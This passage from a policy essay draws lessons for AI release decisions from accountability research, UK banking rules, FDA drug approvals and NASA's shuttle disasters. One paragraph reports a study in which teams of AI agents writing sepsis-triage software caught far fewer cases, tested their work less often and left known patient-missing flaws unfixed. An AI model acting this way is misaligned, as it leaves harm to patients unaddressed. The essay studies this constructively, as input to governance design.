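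In a much longer experiment, outcome accountability led to more accurate forecasts than process accountability. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, randomly assigned more than a thousand volunteers to different forms of accountability in a ten-month forecasting tournament with 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy were more accurate than those who answered for following good forecasting practice, and the gap grew over time. But those who answered for their process were better at sharing what they knew, and people who read their explanations made more accurate forecasts. Combining the two led to more accurate forecasts than process accountability alone and better sharing than outcome accountability alone.

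Those forecasters learned the answers to their questions within months, whereas even a reckless release will probably turn out well. Suppose one chief executive approves only models with a 0.2% chance of causing a disaster, and another approves models with a 2% chance. After ten releases each, the first has a 98% chance of having caused no disaster, and the second has an 82% chance. Judging the two by results will usually fail to distinguish them, and can succeed only after a disaster has happened.

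A board that wants its chief executive to take care must therefore judge her mainly on how she decides. It can also hold her accountable for some outcomes by asking her for predictions it can check soon, such as how long outsiders will take to break Heron's safeguards, or how many accounts the company will have to close for abuse in the first month. She would then have a record of being right or wrong about something other than disasters. Asking the reviewers for written reasons should also help them share what they know.

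### Naming names in British banks

The UK has tried to make senior bankers personally answerable for decisions across the industry. Parliament set up a commission on banking standards in 2012, after traders at several banks manipulated LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. The commission reported in June 2013 that senior bankers had escaped blame by claiming either that they did not know what was happening or that everyone had taken the decision together. It called the second excuse the "Murder on the Orient Express" defence, after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects took part in the killing.

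The response was the Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in March 2016. A regulator must approve people before they take the most senior jobs. Each has a written statement of their responsibilities, and the bank keeps a map of how these fit together, so that someone is responsible for every important area. Managers can share a responsibility in limited cases, such as a job share, but then each normally answers for all of it. Boards and committees still make decisions together.

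When a bank breaks the rules, the regulator can act against the manager responsible for the area involved if it can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped the idea before the regime took effect. The test is therefore closer to process accountability than to strict liability for results. Parliament also created a crime, with a sentence of up to seven years in prison, for senior managers whose reckless decisions cause a bank to fail.

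Official evaluations of the regime have been favourable. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers and markets, found in 2019 that senior managers generally understood what they were accountable for. In 2020 the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' safety, reported that about 95% of the firms it surveyed thought the regime had improved individual behaviour. This evidence is weak because the firms were answering their own regulator, and because the regime applied to all banks at once, leaving no similar British banks for comparison.

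Few managers have faced public penalties. In 2018 the two regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter. He did this himself, so the case did not test the excuse that a group made the decision.

A case at another bank, TSB, comes closer to an AI release. In April 2018 TSB moved about five million customers to a new computer system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer, £81,620 for not doing enough to make sure that TSB supervised its main IT supplier properly. The fine concerned his own area, not the board's decision to go ahead with the move. Under the regime, it was easier to hold someone responsible for the supplier's readiness than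 for the launch. An AI company that copied the regime would need to name an owner for the release decision, as well as for security, testing and monitoring.

The small number of cases may mean that managers have become more careful, or that regulators find it difficult to prove that someone failed to take reasonable steps. Firms have complained about the paperwork. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed reforms intended to halve the regime's burden, partly by requiring advance approval for fewer appointments and loosening the rules for less senior staff. The proposals kept the principle that named managers are responsible for specific areas.

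### A team of AI agents

Teams of AI agents can show a similar effect. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude models to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals of catching nearly every case and keeping costs low were incompatible. With the most capable model, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when the software was written by a manager and eight programmers, all AI agents, than when a single agent wrote it. Teams were less likely to test the finished program and, when they found that it was missing patients, less likely to fix it. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy was to name a safety lead, with permission to change anyone's work, and to give every agent a written safety specification. The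 evidence that diffusion of responsibility caused the gap was weaker on a second task, recommending news articles.

This is only an analogy for a release committee. The agents had no careers or shares to protect and no fear of blame, and every member of a team was a copy of the same model. They were also dividing up a job, whereas a committee votes on finished work. Their failure resembles the unread appendix more than the mouse experiment, because each agent kept to its own part and none had the job of checking the whole. The safety lead also had the power to fix what it found, so a company that gave someone the title without that power would be trying a different remedy.

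### A committee with a named owner

A company could keep its committee and still make one person accountable for the release. The chief executive would sign the decision, as the government's authorizing official does, and the reviewers would advise her or hold vetoes. None of the studies here compares this arrangement with a committee or a single decision-maker, but together they suggest how it could fail.

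If reviewers only advise the chief executive, they may take less care because they see the decision as hers. A reviewer who expects to be ignored has almost no chance of changing the decision, like a member of a large committee who expects to lose the vote. The company can reduce this problem by making each reviewer sign for a finding in her own field, such as whether the monitoring works. That finding will be right or wrong whatever the chief executive does with it. The chief executive may also use the reviewers' approval as an excuse. The rules would have to exclude that approval as a defence and require her to write her own reasons.

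Giving other people vetoes need not weaken the named owner's responsibility for a false release. If Heron cannot launch without her signature, she could have stopped it, however many others agreed. She may feel less responsible when four colleagues have signed before her, so she has a reason to write down her view before seeing theirs. A committee with a named owner therefore probably keeps most of the benefits of both arrangements for false releases.

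Responsibility is harder to assign when a model is wrongly held back. If a reviewer vetoes Heron's release, the chief executive can fairly say that the delay was not her decision, and the reviewer can say that she was only being careful. Anyone who uses a veto should therefore sign for it, give reasons and set a date for reviewing the model again.

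## Drug approval: reviewers, advisory panels and the official who signs

For decades, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had staff scientists review the evidence on a new drug and one official sign the decision. A panel of outside experts sometimes votes on the drug as well, and the official may overrule both groups. When the agency approves a drug, it publishes much of the file, so outsiders can often see who disagreed and who prevailed.

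### From application to signature

A company tests its drug on patients and sends the results to the FDA. The agency first checks whether the application is complete enough to review. Physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and other specialists then assess the parts they know best. An ordinary review takes about 10 to 12 months and ends with an approval or a "complete response", a letter that turns down the application as it stands and lists its problems. The company can fix the problems and apply again, so a refusal often only delays approval.

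Before deciding whether to approve a drug, the FDA can consult an advisory committee. Most members are outside doctors and scientists, and a few represent patients, consumers or industry. They meet in public and vote on questions the FDA has written. The agency does not have to follow their advice. Under the federal rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee*, the commissioner, who heads the agency, has "sole discretion" over what to do.

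The commissioner seldom signs approvals personally. The FDA's *New Drug Applications, Abbreviated New Drug Applications, and their Supplements* (2026), an order of 30 March, delegates that power to a list of officials. For a drug with a new active ingredient, the head of the office that covers the disease, a deputy or someone more senior can sign. For most other drugs, the head of a division within that office can sign. None of them may delegate the power further. Several people could therefore approve the same drug, and if they disagree, the most senior one involved prevails.

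The drug centre, the part of the FDA that handles most medicines, has a procedure for such disagreements. The FDA's *Equal Voice* (2025) requires the centre to name one decision-maker for each decision. She must consult every relevant discipline, tell the staff what she plans to decide, and write a memorandum explaining how she considered their differing views. A reviewer who still objects can file a written dispute and appeal to the next manager up, then to the head of the centre and finally to the commissioner's office. Whoever decides the appeal should also sign the decision on the drug.

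Under this procedure no reviewer has a veto, but a determined one can make a more senior person take responsibility for overruling her. If the head of safety at Heron's company objected to releasing the model, a product chief who wanted to go ahead would have to persuade the chief executive to sign for it. The public would then have the name of the person who made the decision, which Apple's system of responsible individuals did not guarantee.

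### How often the FDA overrules its panels

Two studies compared panel votes with the FDA's later decisions, and they seem to disagree about whether the panels or the agency are more cautious. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang et al., 2019) examined 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015. The FDA departed from the panel's advice 22% of the time. In three-quarters of those cases it was more restrictive than the panel, for example by refusing a product the panel had supported. It was more permissive in only about 21 of the 376 cases.

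In *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023) studied 409 advisory panel meetings on prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021. They could compare 298 votes with an FDA decision, and the agency had followed 262 of them (88%). When it departed from a vote on a new drug, it had usually approved a drug the panel opposed.

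Much of this contradiction disappears when the two studies are compared over the same follow-up period. Zhang's team followed each decision for a year, while Daval's main figures run to November 2022. Daval and colleagues also published one-year figures for new drugs.

| Panel's vote on a new drug | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
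| Against | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

The second column has fewer drugs because it leaves out eight votes that a later panel replaced. After one year the FDA had gone against 30 votes, and in 22 of those cases (73%) it had not approved a drug the panel supported, almost the same share as in the earlier study. By November 2022 it had gone against 25 votes, and in 20 of those cases it had approved a drug the panel opposed. Among drugs that eventually won approval, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. Many companies probably returned with better evidence, so the FDA was not always overruling its advisers when it approved a drug they had rejected, though it seldom asked them to review the new evidence.

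Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA was more likely to depart from a panel whose members were divided. A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the panels have much influence. Daval and colleagues suggest that advisers may persuade the agency, or may only predict what it was going to do anyway. The agency might also arrange a panel to favour the decision it wants. The percentages also don't show whether the agency or the panel was right when they disagreed. Judging that requires looking at what happened to particular drugs.

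### Thalidomide and the sixty-day clock

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. Under the law at the time, a company had to show only that its drug was safe, and could start selling it after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

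Kelsey thought the safety evidence was poor. She kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. Merrell contacted the agency about 50 times and complained to her superiors, who supported her. After reading a British report of nerve damage, she also asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy. In late 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Merrell withdrew its application in March 1962. The United States had few cases, and most of them came from supplies Merrell had given doctors for experimental use.

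Kelsey kept the drug off the market without formal authority to refuse it for good. She could demand more evidence, and her superiors let her keep doing so, but if she had missed a deadline, the drug could have gone on sale by default. Congress reversed that default in 1962, so that a new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, and required companies to prove that their drugs work.

The story is a good argument for letting one stubborn reviewer delay a release, but it is famous because the drug turned out to be terrible. Few people remember a reviewer who delayed a useful drug for 18 months, and patients who died waiting for it would not have known who delayed it.

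### Eteplirsen and the director who disagreed with her staff

Duchenne muscular dystrophy affects about one boy in 3,600. Patients lack the protein dystrophin, so their muscles waste away, and they usually die between their teens and their thirties. In 2016 no approved drug treated the underlying disease. The company Sarepta wanted to sell eteplirsen, which might help about 13% of patients by making their muscles produce a shortened form of dystrophin.

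Sarepta was seeking accelerated approval, which lets the FDA approve a drug for a serious disease on indirect evidence if the company studies the drug further. That evidence must be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit. For eteplirsen, the evidence was the amount of dystrophin in muscle samples. Unger (2016) reported in *Agency Scientific Dispute* that samples from 12 patients in one study showed an average rise of about 0.2% to 0.3% of the normal level after 48 weeks. Only one patient gained more than 1%.

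In April 2016, before Sarepta submitted those results, the outside panel had voted 7 to 6 that the evidence from an earlier study, also of 12 patients, did not meet the standard. The review team unanimously favoured refusal, as did Ellis Unger, whose office would normally have signed the decision, and John Jenkins, the head of the Office of New Drugs. But Janet Woodcock, who ran the whole drug centre, decided to approve the drug.

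Woodcock and Unger agreed that eteplirsen raised dystrophin at least slightly, but disagreed about whether such a small rise was likely to help anyone, and no regulation defined "reasonably likely". Having more reviewers recheck the laboratory work could not have settled this, because someone had to decide how much uncertainty was acceptable for boys with a fatal disease and no alternative. *Aducanumab, Accelerated Approvals & the Agency* gives reason to worry that the FDA made that judgment inconsistently. The agency had rejected an earlier Duchenne drug that Sarepta's competitors tested in three randomised trials with 290 patients, whereas eteplirsen's key study had 12.

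Unger appealed. Woodcock had finished her memorandum on 14 July, two days before he finished his, according to Pink Sheet's *Exondys 51 Clinical Development Timeline* (2016). BioSpace's *This Is Why Woodcock OKed Sarepta’s DMD Drug* reported his later complaint that she had decided before carefully considering his final review, and that her conclusion was "simply a judgment call".

The appeal went to a board chaired by Luciana Borio, the acting chief scientist. The board's job was to judge only the process. Borio (2016), in *Scientific Dispute Resolution Appeal regarding Eteplirsen*, reported that Unger had been able to present his views and that the centre had considered the relevant evidence. The board nevertheless urged the commissioner, Robert Califf, to review the scientific dispute himself or ask a panel of experts to do it. Califf instead deferred to Woodcock. According to Pink Sheet's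 *Exondys Approval*, he said he had no technical expertise beyond that of the people already involved. The FDA approved the drug in September, nearly four months after its target date of 26 May.

Unger's dissent therefore reached the top of the agency, but no one above Woodcock decided whether he was right. A board of directors could treat Heron the same way, by checking that the executives had held the required meetings and then deferring to them on the risk. The system did establish who was responsible. Woodcock gave her reasons in writing and the public could read the objections, which is more than Hamilton expected of a council. Even so, no one reversed her decision, and she later served as acting commissioner.

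Her decision is still hard to judge. *Recalibrating Therapeutic Priorities for Duchenne Muscular Dystrophy* estimates from follow-up studies that drugs of this type may preserve walking for another 1.5 to 1.8 years, which is less than steroids alone achieve. A family might still consider the extra time worthwhile.

### Aducanumab and the question the panel never answered

Biogen stopped two large trials of aducanumab, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease, in March 2019 because the drug seemed to be failing. When the company analysed more data, one trial appeared to show that a high dose slowed patients' decline, but the other did not. In November 2020 the FDA asked its panel whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain, and nobody said yes.

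In June 2021, the FDA granted aducanumab accelerated approval because the drug removed amyloid plaques, deposits in the brain that many scientists think contribute to Alzheimer's disease. The agency had not asked its advisory panel to vote on that rationale. Three panel members resigned in protest, including Aaron Kesselheim, who later co-wrote the study by Daval's team.

Whoever writes the question for an advisory committee can limit what the committee's answer rules out. Heron's reviewers might reject a full public release, and the chief executive might then launch a "research preview" open to millions of people, saying that the reviewers never voted on a preview. A company could prevent this by sending any new justification or form of release back to the same reviewers.

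The panel's view eventually mattered, though the FDA did not withdraw the approval. In 2022 Medicare, the government health programme for older Americans, restricted payment for aducanumab mostly to patients in clinical trials. Few people bought it, and in January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop selling the drug, citing commercial reasons.

### Elevidys and the limits of reversal

Sarepta also makes Elevidys, a one-time gene therapy for Duchenne. In June 2023 Peter Marks, who ran the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products, approved it for four- and five-year-olds over his reviewers' objections. This time the outside panel had voted 8 to 6 for approval. A larger trial then missed its main goal. In June 2024 Marks overruled his staff again and extended the approval to older patients, including those who could no longer walk.

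In 2025 Sarepta disclosed that two teenagers who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after treatment with Elevidys, and it stopped supplying the drug to such patients. In July, after it became public that a man had died in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy, the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused, then agreed three days later. The following week the FDA allowed shipments to resume for patients who could walk. In November it limited the approval to those patients and added its strongest type of warning. Elevidys remains approved in the United States, but European regulators refused to approve it in 2025.

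Marks had left the agency before the July dispute. People around the health secretary had forced him out in March over vaccine policy, not over Elevidys. A named decision-maker can leave before the results of a decision are known, which is another reason to judge such people on how they decided.

The deaths do not fully vindicate the reviewers either, since they had mainly doubted that Elevidys worked. But they do show how a veto differs from a later reversal. If Marks's staff had held a veto in 2024, the approval would not have covered patients who could not walk. The reversal came only after patients had died, and the manufacturer resisted it at first. It also could not undo treatments already given, because a gene therapy cannot be removed from a patient.

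### Europe's voting committee

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) gives the main judgment to a committee. Each European Union country appoints a member, and the committee can add a few experts. Two members from different countries usually lead each drug's assessment. The committee tries to reach consensus. If it can't, it votes, and a favourable opinion needs an absolute majority. Members who disagree can publish their reasons. The European Commission then makes the legally binding decision and almost always follows the committee's opinion.

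The EMA, where a committee votes, is somewhat slower than the FDA, where one official signs. For drugs approved between 2011 and 2015, Downing, Zhang and Ross found a median total review time of 383 days at the EMA and 306 at the FDA. The agencies also differ in how they handle urgent drugs and how long they wait for companies to answer questions, so the 77-day gap does not measure the time a committee needs to vote. Even with one person signing, the FDA took about ten months. Reviewers spend most of that time examining the evidence, which is necessary under any approval rule.

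The European committee rejected aducanumab in December 2021. It found that the two main trials had conflicting results, that removing amyloid had no proven link to patients getting better, and that the drug could cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. Biogen withdrew its European application the following April. The committee also refused eteplirsen and Elevidys. American officials had approved all three drugs despite strong opposition from advisers or staff.

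These are three of the most disputed approvals in recent FDA history, so they cannot show that committees are generally more cautious. The FDA would also have refused eteplirsen if Woodcock had followed her reviewers. An official who rarely overrules her staff may make much the same decisions as a committee that usually follows its assessors.

Europe has also done the opposite, conditionally authorising ataluren, another Duchenne drug, which the FDA never approved. When later evidence was disappointing, the committee recommended in 2023 that the authorisation should lapse. The Commission asked it to reconsider, and the drug kept its authorisation until March 2025. A committee that can only make recommendations may have to wait for someone else to act, whether it recommends a release or a withdrawal.

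### What changed in 2025 and 2026

FDA advisory panels met 50 times in 2012 and 18 times in 2021, according to Daval and colleagues. They cite another study that found a panel had reviewed more than half of the new drugs approved in 2010 but only 6% of those approved in 2021. In 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said he wanted to move away from panels on individual drugs altogether. The agency has not abolished them, and in September 2026 it announced a national drive to recruit members.

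A recent FDA panel shows why it matters who is chosen to advise. In July 2026 the agency asked outside advisers about easing restrictions on several peptides, unapproved substances popular with followers of the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Before the meeting, Perrone (2026) reported in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote the unproven chemicals* that some of the advisers were advocates of the products. Fidler (2026) reported in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that the panel narrowly backed wider use of four peptides despite a lack of good evidence. Critics of AI ethics boards likewise fear that whoever picks the members can get the advice they want.

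While outside advice became rarer, senior officials took a larger part in some reviews. In June 2025 the commissioner, Marty Makary, announced a programme of "national priority vouchers" meant to cut a review to one or two months. The FDA's *Commissioner’s National Priority Voucher Review Council* (2026) sets rules for a council that discusses each drug shortly before the decision. Its members include the heads of the two centres, several other senior officials and advisers to the commissioner, with experts from the reviewing office. The commissioner chairs the discussion but does not vote on whether a drug merits approval.

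The review team presents its recommendation. The council then votes by simple majority on whether the drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The head of the relevant centre considers both views and sends the team a written recommendation. Neither the recommendations nor the vote is binding. According to the FDA's *The Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* (2026), a set of slides for staff, the goal is for the usual office or division director to sign, although more senior managers may override the decision.

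Formally, a specialist makes the decision after hearing from a committee and after her superior has told her in writing what he thinks. The research on accountability found that people tend to move towards the known views of those they answer to. If she signs an approval she privately doubts, her name will be on it even though the pressure came from her superior. The appeal procedure avoids this problem by making the official who overrules a reviewer sign instead.

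Critics also doubted the council's independence. CSPI (2026), an American consumer group, pointed out that many council members report directly to the commissioner. BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* reported that a congressman went further, alleging that political leaders had made the approvals "almost wholly" themselves. The written rules contradict him, but they don't show how free junior officials feel to refuse.

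The programme was fast. Of the 22 drugs with vouchers, 12 had won approval, several of them at least eight months sooner than usual, according to Reuters figures cited in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). The FDA did this while adding a committee, so an extra vote need not slow a decision much if everyone gives it priority. But speed can come from hurrying the reviewers instead. Peter Stein, a former head of the Office of New Drugs, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. It will take years to learn whether the faster reviews missed anything important.

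Makary left in May 2026, and the agency has issued no new vouchers since. Reuters reported in November that it had shelved the programme, which the health department denies. The council did not vet the two voucher drugs approved most recently, and career scientists again control the timetable for the remaining nine. By December the FDA still had no permanent commissioner, and Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that one acting head was replacing another. Approvals continued because dozens of lower-ranking officials can sign them. An AI company whose rules require the chief executive's personal approval would need to decide who can sign, and who can refuse, when that job is vacant.

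### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The biggest difference is who employs the reviewers. FDA staff cannot own shares in drug companies, and their pay does not depend on a drug's sales. Heron's reviewers work for the seller and may own shares in it. They have more in common with the Merrell scientists who prepared the thalidomide application than with Kelsey, who could refuse to hurry because Merrell had no power over her job. If a company copied the FDA's sequence of review, advice and signature, its reviewers would still lack that independence.

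The FDA's independence is limited. Fees from drug companies pay for much of its reviewing, and a 2022 congressional investigation criticised how closely its staff had worked with Biogen on aducanumab. Patients and politicians also press it to approve drugs. However, FDA officials do not expect to get rich from a drug's launch.

The standard of evidence also comes from outside the company. A drug company cannot change the law when its trial fails, whereas an AI developer can revise the safety policy it wrote for itself. The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug works. In his appeal over eteplirsen, Unger wrote that this typically means two studies, each with a result that chance alone would produce less than 5% of the time. Half of those chance results would make the drug look harmful, so a useless drug has about a 2.5% chance of looking beneficial in one study. The chance in two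 independent studies is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 1 in 1,600.

That calculation resembles two-key approval, with separate experiments as the two keys. An AI company could do something similar by letting no one approve a release until two testing teams, working separately and using different methods, have both found Heron's safeguards adequate. But nobody yet knows how to test for a rare catastrophe as cleanly as a drug trial tests a painkiller.

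Even a legal standard leaves room for judgment, as the argument over "reasonably likely" showed. A company arguing over whether a residual risk is "acceptable" has no legislature or court to define the word.

Drugs and AI models also put different people at risk. A drug's side effects mostly harm patients who chose to take it and may benefit from it. A boy with Duchenne might reasonably accept a danger that a healthy person would refuse, which is a reason to give officials like Woodcock and Marks some flexibility. If Heron caused harm, most of the victims would be people who never used it, so the case for overriding cautious reviewers is weaker.

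An AI model is sometimes easier to withdraw than a drug. If Heron runs only on the company's own computers, engineers can switch it off in minutes, while the FDA needed days to stop shipments of Elevidys. Published weights are harder to withdraw than any drug. A recalled drug eventually runs out, but anyone who has the weights can make more copies, even for people who did not have the model when the company tried to withdraw it.

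## Spacecraft launches and the handling of dissent

NASA cannot call back a rocket after launch, so a warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can stop the launch in time. Approval for a space shuttle launch passed through four levels of management. Contractors first certified in writing that their parts were ready. Project managers at NASA's centres then signed, followed by the manager of the whole shuttle programme and finally an associate administrator at headquarters. NASA used this procedure before both the successful flights and the Challenger disaster.

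### The night before Challenger

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its two booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. The Rogers Commission reconstructed the decision to launch in its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*.

NASA already knew the seals could fail. In July 1985, after finding damage on an earlier flight, it placed a formal constraint on further launches. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall centre, waived the constraint for six flights in a row, and officials at the top two levels did not know the constraint existed.

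On the afternoon of 27 January, the temperature forecast for launch time was about 26°F (−3°C). Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, were alarmed. The coldest seals on any previous flight had been 53°F (12°C), and on that flight gas had leaked past the first of the two seals in a joint. In a call at 5:45 p.m., Thiokol staff told Marshall that they favoured a delay. Marshall's deputy manager for shuttle projects understood this as a recommendation not to launch and suggested warning the programme manager, Arnold Aldrich. The deputy's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions and decided not to tell Aldrich.

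A second call began at 8:45 p.m. with 34 people. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol seal specialist, explained that cold rubber would be slower to close the gap, as if a brick rather than a sponge were being pushed into a crack. Someone asked him to quantify the danger, and he could not. Someone else pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F (24°C). Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had leaked much more. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, then recommended against launching below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran the company's booster programme, supported him.

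George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was "appalled", but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Thiokol therefore had something close to a veto. Mulloy disputed Thiokol's reasoning and objected that the company was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a flight, and that the rule might ground the shuttle until April. Kilminster asked for five minutes to confer in private.

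The private meeting lasted half an hour. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson used sketches and photographs to argue against launching, and no engineer spoke in favour. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision, and asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth manager, Calvin Wiggins, then agreed to recommend launch without polling the engineers. In *Ethical Decisions*, Boisjoly later called the meeting an unethical way to make the decision.

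At about 11 p.m. Kilminster read out the new recommendation. Reinartz asked whether anyone on the call disagreed, and nobody answered. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept objecting after the call but was told the matter was not his concern. Around midnight Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about rough seas that might prevent ships from recovering parts of the boosters, but did not mention the seals. The launch director, the head of the launch site, Aldrich and Jesse Moore, the associate administrator at the top of the chain, all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections.

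The procedure let Thiokol stop the launch, but Thiokol gave up that power under pressure from its customer. Two-key approval can fail in the same way if the person holding one key depends on the person holding the other. The engineers had stated the danger openly to the people who then decided, so this was not a hidden profile, in which nobody puts the facts together.

### Proving that a launch is unsafe

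Lund told the Rogers Commission that Thiokol normally had to satisfy NASA that its boosters were ready. He changed his mind, he said, because that evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not do so.

No engineer could have met that standard. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, pointed out that five of the joints held even on the day of the disaster, so a proof that they would all fail would have been wrong. If each of the six booster joints had an independent 10% chance of failing, any particular joint would probably hold, but the chance of at least one failing would be 1 − 0.9^6, or 47%. An engineer who has to prove that a launch will fail will usually lose the argument, even when the chance of failure is close to 50%.

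On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, which built the shuttle's orbiter, was worried that ice on the launch pad might damage it. One of its vice-presidents testified that he had told NASA that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly". The head of Rockwell's shuttle division considered this a recommendation against launching, but NASA's director of shuttle engineering did not. The ice played no part in the accident. The Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous, but also criticised NASA for appearing to require proof that the launch was unsafe.

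### Two explanations of the decision

The Rogers Commission blamed a flawed decision process. It concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, against their engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also criticised Marshall for trying to settle serious problems internally instead of reporting them upwards. The Commission thought the final decision-makers would probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. The launch director and others testified that they would have stopped the launch, but they said this with hindsight, after seven people had died.

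This interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident, according to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall centre. The sociologist Diane Vaughan challenged it in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), arguing that the managers had mostly followed NASA's rules and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the seals. When the first damaged seals came back from a safe flight, engineers and managers studied them and judged the damage acceptable. They then compared later damage with what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people come to treat a departure from the original standard as normal because it has not yet caused a disaster.

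Some of the Commission's evidence supports Vaughan's account. Aldrich testified that the booster project had stopped classing seal erosion as an anomaly, so he did not learn of it through NASA's system for tracking anomalies. Mulloy defended the existing launch rules by pointing to 24 successful flights. But her account explains the years before the launch better than the final evening, when the engineers recognised that the cold was outside their experience and their managers overruled them.

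The two explanations suggest different remedies. If the Commission was right, the main task is to get objections to the person at the top. On Vaughan's account, Moore might have heard the objection, consulted Marshall's experts, and been told that the seals had always held, so he would also have needed advice from someone who still judged the seals by the original standard.

Heron's company could drift in the same way. Suppose an expert needs ten hours to find a jailbreak in the first version it releases, eight hours in the second, and six in the third. Each new version looks only slightly worse than the one before, which caused no disaster, so the committee approves it. A reviewer who compared the third version with the first would see that the time needed to break the safeguards had fallen by 40%.

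### Columbia and the photographs nobody took

During the launch of the shuttle Columbia in January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and struck the shuttle's left wing. Foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to see these strikes mainly as a maintenance problem.

Engineers studying the strike wanted the Defense Department to photograph the wing in orbit. The mission management team, the committee in charge of the flight, did not pursue the request. Its chair, Linda Ham, looked for someone with a mandatory need for the pictures and found nobody who claimed one. The engineers could not demonstrate that need without knowing how bad the damage was, and they wanted the photographs to find that out. The committee was supposed to meet daily but met only five times during the 16-day flight. After hearing that the foam posed no danger to the crew, it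 moved on to other business. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing and Columbia broke up, killing its crew of seven.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board published its report in August 2003. It found that engineers had again had to prove that a situation was unsafe, as they had before the Challenger launch, and it used Diane Vaughan's work to compare the two accidents. Photographs of the wing would have helped only if NASA could then have repaired it or launched a second shuttle to rescue the crew, which the board considered risky but possible.

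The board called for an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on any exceptions to them. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. A NASA article (2013) traces the agency's current technical authority and its protection for dissenters to the board's findings.

### How NASA handles dissent

The governance handbook from NASA (2020), as amended in December 2023, describes both arrangements. Technical authority comes from the administrator, who heads the agency, through a separate line from the programme managers. Its three branches cover engineering, safety and health. The people who hold it give an independent view of each programme's risks and rule on requests to depart from technical requirements. Their funding does not come from the programmes they check. NASA's older guidance, *Technical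 Authority Process*, cites the principle that nobody can grade "his or her own work". Mulloy in effect graded his own work when he waived the constraint on the boosters he managed.

The programme manager remains responsible for a safe and successful mission. If she disagrees with a technical authority, the dispute moves up the hierarchy, to the administrator if necessary. A technical authority can therefore force a more senior person to decide, but cannot block a launch that the administrator wants.

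NASA gives individuals a similar right. A team member who thinks a decision is seriously wrong can register a formal dissent. She and the people she disagrees with then jointly present the facts they agree on, their positions and their reasons to the next level of management. If she is dissatisfied with the result, she can keep appealing until she reaches the administrator. Anyone who overrules her must explain why to her and to those higher up. The dissenter therefore decides whether her objection goes higher, whereas before the Challenger launch Reinartz made that decision about Thiokol's objection.

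The procedure still has weaknesses. A formal dissent needs a "clear and sound rationale", and a hostile manager could use that phrase to demand the kind of proof that Boisjoly could not give. Staff may also hesitate to start a process that NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* called "a big deal". The handbook applies to contractors only as far as their contracts provide, so an engineer who works for a contractor, as Boisjoly did, might have no right to file a formal dissent.

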